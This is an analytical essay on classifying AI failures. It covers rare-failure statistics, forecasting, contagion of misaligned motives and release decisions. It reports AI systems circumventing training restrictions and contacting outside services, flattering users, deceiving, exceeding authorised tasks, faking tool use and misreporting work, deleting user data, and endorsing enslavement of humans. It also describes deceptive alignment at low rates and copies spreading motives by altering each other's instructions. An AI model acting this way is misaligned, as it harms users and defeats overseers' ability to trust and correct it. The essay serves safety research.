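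If Shah's movable boundary is placed just before the incident, the answer depends on what "already" means. It could mean that the reward function was already set up to penalise such acts. If this was the agent's first, no penalty had yet affected it and good feedback on everything else had failed to prevent it, so it was a generalization failure. "Already" could also mean that the agent had been penalised for similar acts and persisted. The incident would then resemble the penalised file deletions, which Shah's scheme doesn't classify well. Developers would need to know which of these happened, because if the penalties had failed, adding more of the same would be a weak remedy. OpenAI uses a simpler label, treating behaviour that circumvents restrictions as misalignment regardless of when it happens.

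### Where harm can begin

An agent training in CoinRun can't hurt anyone outside the game, so its failures start to matter only when training ends. The September agent, however, was still in training when about eighteen of its questions reached a chatbot outside the company. This was not a disaster, but OpenAI's safety argument had depended on the assumption that the model could not reach an outside service.

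OpenAI had already begun to account for the risk that a model could cause harm without being released. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reach the "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development for those that reach "Critical", whether or not the company plans to deploy them. A week after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

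OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) replaces the single boundary with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI relies more on isolating and monitoring a model during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gets wider access. Outsiders have only partly checked these protections. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

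Release still greatly increases the number of people a system can affect, but a system can now do harm before release. For the exclusion view, reviews may be a better boundary than the end of learning. At a review, people look at how a system has behaved and decide whether to give it more access. Plaut asks why anyone deployed a misbehaving system, and one can similarly ask why the reviewers let it through. They either missed or accepted any failure that occurred before the review. By that standard, the behaviour in OpenAI's July report was already an old failure when staff got the model back, even if it had been new when they first used it.

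## Whether a rare failure at large scale is anything new

Reviewers see only part of what a system does before release, so they can miss a fault simply because it is rare. The coding agent with the unnoticed failure deletes files in 1 episode out of 100,000. If its developers read 1,000 transcripts at random, their chance of seeing a deletion is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1{,}000}\approx 0.01,$$

or about 1%. With ten deletions among the million transcripts, they would have to read about 260,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. After release, the same rate produces about 1,000 deletions in 100 million tasks.

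The agent with the unsampled failure deletes files in 1 episode out of 10 million. The chance that it never does so in a million training episodes is $(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 90%, so developers who read every transcript would probably find no deletions. Users can expect ten deletions in their 100 million tasks, and the chance that they see none is about 1 in 22,000.

Only the number of tasks differs between training and deployment here. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that undetected failures can arise this way without any distribution shift. Developers might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, but they couldn't do that for hundreds of millions in deployment.

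### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails at rate $p$ and developers check $n$ independent episodes. The chance that they find no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials would be less than 5%. Statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

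If a million episodes contain no deletions, the upper bound on the deletion rate is therefore 3 in a million, which still allows 300 deletions in 100 million tasks. If the developers read only 1,000 of the transcripts and find no deletions, the bound allows 300,000. To lower it to one expected deletion in 100 million tasks, they would need 300 million episodes without a deletion, three times as many as the tasks the agent will ever carry out for users.

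The rule also assumes that the checkers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, the bound doubles. The rule applies to a finished agent on fresh tasks, but during training the agent was still changing and was learning from the training tasks. A training record with no recorded failures is therefore weaker evidence than a test of the same size with none.

### Error on the sample and error on the distribution

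Learning theory has an older sense of "generalization" that does not require conditions to change. The sample error of an agent is the share of episodes in the sample in which it fails, and its distribution error is its probability of failing in an episode from the whole distribution:

$$\hat L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{failure in episode }i],\qquad L=\Pr_{\mathcal D}[\text{failure}].$$

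An agent generalizes badly in this sense if $L$ is well above $\hat L$. Both refer to the same distribution $\mathcal D$.

The unsampled deletions have a sample error of 0 and a distribution error of 1 in 10 million, so they are a generalization failure, though a very small one. For the unnoticed deletions, both errors are about 1 in 100,000. The sample represented the distribution accurately, but the developers didn't read enough of it. The statistical definition therefore separates two kinds of deletion that Plaut's phrase "not observed due to rarity" groups together.

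The general framework that Shah and colleagues use, which doesn't require distribution shift, fits the statistical view here. A footnote defines the training dataset as the inputs on which the algorithm calculates losses and gradients, so a deletion that never happened in training is outside it. Ten deletions in 100 million tasks would hardly meet their definition of goal misgeneralization, though, because the agent still performs the intended task well by almost any average.

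A rate of 1 in 10 million can also arise in two ways. The agent might always delete files in an unusual kind of repository that makes up one task in 10 million. Or it might have a 1-in-10-million chance of deleting files in any repository, because a language model chooses its output partly at random. In the first case, the agent has learned something that worked in training and doesn't work in a new situation, which is what people normally mean by misgeneralization. In the second, the agent could delete files on a task it has already done properly, so the situation need not be new. The statistical definition treats the two cases alike because it counts the random choices as part of the episode.

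The example of the unusual repository also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a situation was merely rare in training or conditions have changed. If a million training tasks included no such repository, its share of the training distribution could be zero or, by the rule of three, as high as 3 in a million. If such repositories then make up 1 in 100 of the users' tasks, conditions have plainly changed. But if they make up 1 in 10 million, developers can't determine whether conditions changed by counting past tasks. The definitions draw an exact line between rare and absent situations, but at such low frequencies developers may be unable to apply it unless they know how their source of tasks works.

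### Forecasting a failure that no test has produced

Counting failures in a test discards information, because it treats an output that narrowly avoided being harmful the same as one that was never likely to be harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use more of this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. They define the elicitation probability $p(x)$ of a query $x$ as the chance that one random output to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. This probability can be 1 in 1,000 even if the model has refused the query every time so far.

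Most of the risk often lies in the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method extrapolates from those:

1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 evaluation queries and measure $p(x)$ for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
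4. Extend the line to rarer queries. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches, then $-\ln n = a\psi_n+b$, where $a$ and $b$ come from the fit.
5. Convert $\psi_n$ back to a probability, $e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It holds approximately if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, and Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that they do.

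Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the top 1% of evaluation queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third when queries become ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the exponent is about −2.7 for the top 0.01% and −1.8 for the top 0.001%. A developer should then expect 100,000 deployment queries to include roughly one that produces the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, though no evaluation query did so more than a tiny fraction of the time.

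Jones and colleagues tested this mainly by asking models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because they could calculate this without generating thousands of outputs. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, and measured how often it chose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions.

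They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Extrapolating from the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
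| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the method usually works fairly well but occasionally fails badly. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

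In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers repeatedly sampled outputs and counted those containing the key word. The average error in forecasting the highest elicitation probability was only 0.17, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

The largest deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation. Going from 1,000 test queries to the billions that a popular model receives would be at least a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold that far, but checking would be expensive. They also deliberately left out distribution shift, and they concede that people trying to misuse a model adapt their queries to it.

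If such forecasts work, they support the view that a rare failure at large scale is nothing new, because the evaluation already contained evidence of it in the form of small probabilities on queries that the model handled properly. An elicitation probability also gives Plaut's phrase "existed in the training environment" a definite meaning when no failure occurred. But the developers have to choose a behaviour before they can measure its probability. They could calculate how likely the coding agent was to issue a delete command at each step of 1,000 ordinary tasks, but only if they had thought to look for deletions.

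### Failures on the same query

A more recent experiment examined the randomness in a model's output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. They first took one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request and had another model judge them.

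| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The requests were identical throughout, so a change of conditions can't explain the increase. Mistakes by the judge could explain part of it. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, then with 10,000 answers per request, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge made far fewer mistakes than that on Olmo's answers, but it might do worse on another model's.

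Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. They compare a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference to its activity while it writes. This produces an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often. They draw answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from the unsafe version $q$ and estimate the original model's harm rate as

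$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $p(x)$ is now the original model's probability of giving answer $x$, and $h(x)$ is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it 1 time in 5. In 500 draws, the original would probably never produce it, while the unsafe version would produce it about 100 times. Each of those answers is given a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000.

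The unsafe version must stay close to the original, because the estimate becomes erratic if the unsafe version mostly gives harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give. Angell and colleagues sometimes blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the opening words and the original finish. They choose the combination using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts on innocent questions, though they picked 20 leading questions for each behavior.

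The match can't confirm the smallest estimates. If 10,000 ordinary samples include no harmful answers, the rule of three only shows that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left such queries out of their comparison, and one of their estimates for Phi-4 is as low as 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. The probability of a file deletion halfway through a long programming session would be harder to estimate.

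Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model produces harmful output. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, none intended to get past the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm rate was about 1 in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. That was the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, so the typical effect is smaller. Still, almost anyone would see the two requests as the same situation. If ordinary users word requests both ways, there is no distribution shift, and a developer who tested only the first wording would greatly underestimate the harm rate.

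They also used these estimates to predict how harmful the worst of a new set of queries would be, and the predictions were close. This was an easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues, because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set (70% of the rewordings versus 30%). If the rewordings were split individually, as the description suggests, nearly every new query also had closely related queries in the evaluation set.

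For failures too rare even for these methods, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability from a network's structure instead of its outputs. If a disaster required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was independently active 1% of the time, its probability would be $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which could be calculated without ever observing the disaster. In a real network, however, the features may be far from independent. When the proposal came out, the approach had not yet done better than importance sampling in experiments.

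### When one failure is too many

A developer with a good estimate of the failure rate still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Ten deletions among 100 million tasks could be low-stakes if every user has a backup.

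Christiano argues that in low-stakes situations, even a distribution shift matters little. The system may do badly when conditions change, but developers keep retraining it on the decisions it actually faces, and it improves before the losses add up. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost, $k$ the delay before new data affect the system's decisions, and $T$ the total number of decisions. His goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

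$$\rho k\sqrt T.$$

Four times as many decisions would then double the total loss and halve the average loss per decision. The argument assumes that developers can score each decision correctly. Mathematicians have proved such bounds only for learning problems simpler than training neural networks, and Christiano relies on a looser argument that networks will behave similarly.

Christiano calls the other half of the problem handling catastrophes. It starts where $\rho$ is so large that the average no longer matters. Daniel Ziegler credits him with this division in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). In the high-stakes setting that Ziegler and colleagues define, a system should do its task well on average and also avoid even one catastrophic failure in deployment. Suppose the coding agent's deletions could destroy the only copy of a hospital's records. For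 a 99% chance that this never happens in 100 million tasks, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 10 billion. By the rule of three, developers would need 30 billion tests without a failure to show a rate that low.

Whether a failure involves a shift doesn't determine how serious it is. Even a single failure can be unacceptable without any shift, while a shift can be harmless if retraining is quick and mistakes do little damage. A developer deciding whether to release the hospital's agent needs to know how often it fails and how much damage that does, and gains little from knowing whether the failure would count as misgeneralization.

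Since they couldn't measure such low rates by sampling, Ziegler and colleagues had people search for failures. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury, which stood in for a catastrophe. Contractors wrote continuations with injuries that the classifier let through, and the researchers added these to its training data. On an ordinary test set, the original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 continuations with injuries and later versions missed 2 or 3, so the extra training brought no improvement on this test. But contractors took longer to fool the final version than the original. With the help of a software tool, they took 26 minutes on average, up from 13, and without it they took 44 minutes, up from 20.

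The search therefore revealed an improvement that the ordinary test was too small to detect. It didn't show how often the classifier would fail in normal use, because the contractors' continuations were unlike the ordinary ones. Jones and colleagues similarly warn that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, or be aimed at the wrong place and miss some that will.

Rare failures could also be deliberate. The Alignment Research Center describes a version of deceptive alignment in which the system doesn't need to tell training from deployment. Because it usually spends longer in deployment, it could act harmfully at a constant low rate. At a rate of 3 in 100 million, it would have about a 3% chance of acting harmfully in a million training episodes and a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 100 million deployment tasks. This deception would be an unsampled failure, but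 it wouldn't depend on a change from supervised to unsupervised conditions, which is Plaut's main reason for counting deception as misgeneralization.

### A rate that may not stay fixed

All these calculations assume that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Alex Mallen questions this in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. He argues that an AI with largely benign motives might adopt a harmful goal in rare circumstances, such as when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real-world task. Tests before release could easily miss this. If the goal is long-term, the AI has a reason to get other copies of itself to pursue it, so a motive that began in one session could become common.

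He suggests several ways it could spread without any change to the model's parameters. Copies of the AI might read misaligned text that another copy left in a shared codebase or on the internet, and produce more like it. A copy with more access to the company's systems might alter the standing instructions or memory files of other copies, or tamper with the servers those copies run on. If models keep learning from their work, it could also spread through that learning.

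In a simple model of contagion, the harmful motive arises independently in ten sessions, and each affected session passes it on to $R$ others on average. If $R$ is 0.5, about 20 sessions will be affected in total, twice the original estimate. If $R$ is 2 and nobody intervenes, the twentieth round of copying alone will affect about 10 million. Developers would have measured the same rate before release in both cases.

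The evidence for this is still thin. Mallen's main example is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which he describes as an odd character trait that spread through public posts. The episode shows that behaviour can spread between conversations, but Grok wasn't carrying out a plan. When he wrote, Mallen thought deliberate spread was still quite unlikely because models were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. He largely agreed with Anthropic's similar judgement about its model Claude Mythos, but he expected these obstacles to disappear soon. He also doubted that the absence of such incidents in past deployments would reassure us much about more capable models.

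The spread of a motive during deployment would also undermine the low-stakes argument, which requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people. Retraining would have to work faster than the motive spreads. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability throughout deployment, which might reveal a rising rate early if developers were already measuring the right behaviour. Mallen wants companies to keep auditing models after release and to stop assuming that a model's motives at the start of a deployment will last until the end.

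A failure that spreads this way is awkward for the exclusion view. The first session may have gone wrong on an ordinary task, by a one-in-ten-million chance, with no change in conditions. The later sessions go wrong because their instructions or files contain something that was not in training. On Plaut's view, the later failures could be misgeneralization even though the failure that started them was not.

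## Whether faults left in place stay as they were seen

A fault can change without spreading from one session to another. Developers may see it at one rate, or in one kind of conversation, and then release a system that shows it more often or in other kinds of conversation. "Observed but not fixed" then describes only part of what users encounter. Plaut infers new conditions from new misbehaviour, which also depends on developers seldom releasing a system they have seen misbehave. OpenAI's recent decisions provide evidence both for and against that assumption.

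### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began reversing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, and the weight of each affects the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

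A small change in how reward signals are weighted can reverse what training favours. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall by $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.5=0.06$. If they have 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.01.

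Before release, the update's results looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

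Plaut allows for faults that developers saw and accepted and for faults they missed, but this one was in between, because the testers noticed a symptom without identifying the problem. The A/B test must have included many sycophantic answers, and the users who liked them made the test look like a success. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the fault improved the number the test measured.

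The updated model presumably flattered people during training too, since training had come to favour it. On Plaut's view, its flattery after release was therefore not misgeneralization, and on Shah's it was a feedback failure. But the consequences of the flattery may have changed more than the behaviour did. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it hadn't made this use a primary focus. Overpraising a poem does little harm, but the same readiness to agree can do a lot of harm to someone about to make an impulsive decision. Part of the failure could therefore resemble that of the scheduling assistant that kept booking restaurants during a pandemic.

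### A known failure rate and a shelved model

The GPT-4o update is only weak evidence against Plaut's premise, because OpenAI hadn't identified the fault. System cards, the documents in which developers report a model's safety tests at release, provide stronger evidence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tabulates figures from the 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. One test in the card used real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21.0% of the harassment prompts and 16.9% of the violence prompts, compared with 19.0% and 9.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. OpenAI had these results when it released the model.

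Releasing the model with this known fault wasn't necessarily reckless. OpenAI had chosen the test prompts because they were difficult, and in ordinary use the model produced disallowed harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 responses, roughly 330 times less often than in the test. A failure rate depends on the prompts as well as the model, so a developer can see a fault in a fifth of test cases and reasonably expect it to be rare after release.

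OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved it. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 for longer and harder tasks with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, and in some of them didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name.

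GPT-6.1 Astra's released predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had similar faults. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. Mint also reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to decide how much risk of unauthorised actions to tolerate in exchange for this persistence.

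Plaut's premise is therefore reliable only for faults bad enough to stop a release. Suppose a developer will not release a coding agent if it sees the agent delete files in more than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If a released agent deletes files in 1 in 100 tasks, either the reviewers missed most of the deletions or something has changed. If it deletes files in 1 in 10,000 tasks, the developer may have seen that rate and accepted it, so the deletions are not evidence that conditions have changed.

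Developers can also change which known faults they tolerate. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would block releases over problems such as deception or poor reliability, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The stricter a developer is about known faults, the better Plaut's inference works for its products.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search, a fault its reviewers had not been looking for. OpenAI researchers call this "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues describe it as a new form of reward hacking, which would mean training had rewarded it. They also report that their automated audit would have found the fault before release if OpenAI had run it then.

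By March 2026, OpenAI was tracking calculator hacking as one of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so when GPT-5.4 came out the fault had moved from "unnoticed" to "seen and unfixed". The behaviour was still much the same, but it had become more frequent, rising from 11.0 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 to 35.2 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4.

Williams and colleagues had tried to forecast such rates. They took real conversations between people and GPT-5.2, cut each off after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. Another model then checked the responses for each kind of misbehaviour. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 responses.

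| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting what work it completed | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

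The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the method and used it to make the forecasts in the table, which they fixed before looking at the results. The rates leave out some kinds of use, such as business accounts and conversations with attached files, and their accuracy depends on the checking model being right.

Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 13 became more common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and 7 became less common. Eleven changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues also tested a simple forecast that every fault would stay as common as it was in the previous model. Their simulation was more accurate than this forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and it wasn't more accurate on average. However, it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 that changed by at least 1.5 times. Assuming that a known fault will stay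 as common as it was is therefore a decent guess for about half of the 20 and a poor one for the rest.

These comparisons are between two models, and OpenAI did more training in between, so they don't show what happens to a fault in a system that nobody changes. Williams and colleagues also looked at week-to-week changes while a single model was in use. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it did between that model and the next. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. Whatever the cause, if a developer measures a fault only once, shortly before release, the figure may be out of date a few weeks later.

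The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. A developer relying on it would have thought that the fault had nearly disappeared, when it had tripled. Most of the error came from differences between the test and the real product, such as how the tools behaved and which software generated the responses, rather than from people asking GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own period of use. They found that if the test setting had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5.

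This makes it harder to decide whether a failure results from changed conditions. Researchers usually describe conditions by the tasks a system gets, such as where the coin is or which repository the agent works in. Here the surrounding software made far more difference than the users' requests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, provide further evidence that the requests weren't the cause. They gave GPT-5.1 about 100,000 public conversations that people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024, and it showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in actual use, so the fault can appear without the requests people make of ChatGPT today.

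### Finding faults that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking also shows that developers can track a fault only after someone has thought to look for it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a list of faults. A reasoning model reads past conversations from users who allow this and looks for ones in which the user's mood worsens. It then considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused the change. The results are grouped so that common problems stand out.

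Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This narrows the search only a little, because if 1% of other conversations contained a violation, 98% of those with a worsening mood would still contain none. The method therefore depends mainly on the reasoning model's judgement, which Sheahan tested on conversations that human experts had labelled. More capable models found more of the real problems without too many false alarms, and GPT-5 did better than the earlier models o3 and o1.

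One of the faults it found resembles the coding agent's. A user wanted an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete only some cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. Someone reading the code beforehand could easily have thought it was correct, and only the user's reply revealed the mistake. In another conversation, the assistant ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue. One such question is harmless, so a reviewer checking one response at a time would have found nothing wrong.

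The method is weak at detecting misbehaviour that users enjoy or don't notice. A sycophantic model may improve people's mood, at least for a while, and someone who gets the right sum has no reason to be upset that the model only pretended to search the web. Sheahan reports that the reasoning model sometimes found problems users hadn't noticed, but something else in the conversation must have worsened their mood first.

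Finding a fault in use also doesn't establish whether it occurred in training. The developers would have to search the training transcripts for it, which is far easier once they know what to look for. They might discover, months after release, that a failure that seemed new had gone unnoticed in training.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a fault that went unnoticed for several generations of models and appeared outside the setting in which training had rewarded it. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. The habit was easy to miss at first because no evaluation score dropped and one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming.

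The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had used to train "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The signal unintentionally gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors than to otherwise similar answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

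In the Nerdy personality, the goblin mentions were a failure of feedback, because the model did what training had rewarded in the setting where training had rewarded it. The published percentages don't prove that the habit spread beyond that personality, since people ask about goblins for ordinary reasons, such as fantasy games. The Decoder also reports that mentions rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, to 2.75 times the earlier level. If both figures describe the same period, the third of mentions that came from outside the Nerdy personality equals about 0.9 times the earlier total, so the Nerdy personality alone could account for the whole increase.

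OpenAI's investigation provides the better evidence of spread. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that mentions of creatures had begun to increase outside the Nerdy personality too. GPT-5.5 also showed the habit in early tests in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where users mostly want working programs rather than whimsical metaphors.

This could have happened in two ways, with different implications for the dispute. The personalities share one network, so an update that makes goblins more likely in a Nerdy answer can make them more likely in every answer. That would be bad generalization from one setting to others. But OpenAI also reuses its models' answers as training examples. If some of those answers contained goblins, the habit would have spread through the data, and faulty training in each new setting would have taught it directly.

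OpenAI includes both in its explanation, saying that later training can spread a rewarded habit, "especially if those outputs are reused" as training data. An experiment could separate the two by training a model with the faulty reward but no reused answers, then checking whether goblins still appeared in other personalities. OpenAI's repairs can't settle the question, because it removed the reward signal, retired the personality and filtered creature words out of the training data as part of the same effort.

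### One history with two kinds of failure

The insecure-code experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name avoids this problem because the researchers controlled the training data. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, a review of earlier research, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to write insecure code without warning the user. In unrelated conversations, the model then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

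The insecure code is not misgeneralization, because the researchers trained the model to write it. The malicious advice appeared in new situations, and none of the fine-tuning examples contained such advice. So a single round of training produced one failure that the model learned directly and another that came from how it generalized. By the earlier comparison of failure rates, all of the malicious advice counts as excess over what the fine-tuning conditions would have produced, but the insecure code on programming tasks does not.

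Someone who follows Plaut could reply that these are two signs of one issue, which had appeared in training. There is some evidence for a common cause. According to ICLR Blogposts, two later studies found patterns of activity inside such models that correspond to a "misaligned persona". Strengthening these patterns causes the broader misbehaviour, and weakening them suppresses it. Perhaps the model learned to act like a malicious character, who would both write insecure code and give bad advice.

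But a shared cause doesn't make two failures the same issue, since sorting failures by cause would exclude CoinRun too. The insecure code and the malicious advice also require different tests to find. A security scanner would detect the code but miss the advice, while a test of the model's conversation could find the advice but miss the code. The argument that they are a single issue would be stronger if correcting the code always corrected the advice. Even then, a developer who had seen only the insecure code and thought it tolerable would not have agreed to release a model that praises the enslavement of humans.

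A more difficult objection is that Shah and colleagues require a model to be trained first to behave well, and Betley and colleagues trained theirs to behave badly. If the requirement applies to the whole system, nothing this model does can be misgeneralization. But then hardly any language model could misgeneralize, because nearly all of them have some fault in training. The requirement therefore has to apply to one kind of behaviour at a time. The model behaved badly as a programmer during fine-tuning but, as far as anyone could tell from its earlier behaviour, well as an adviser.

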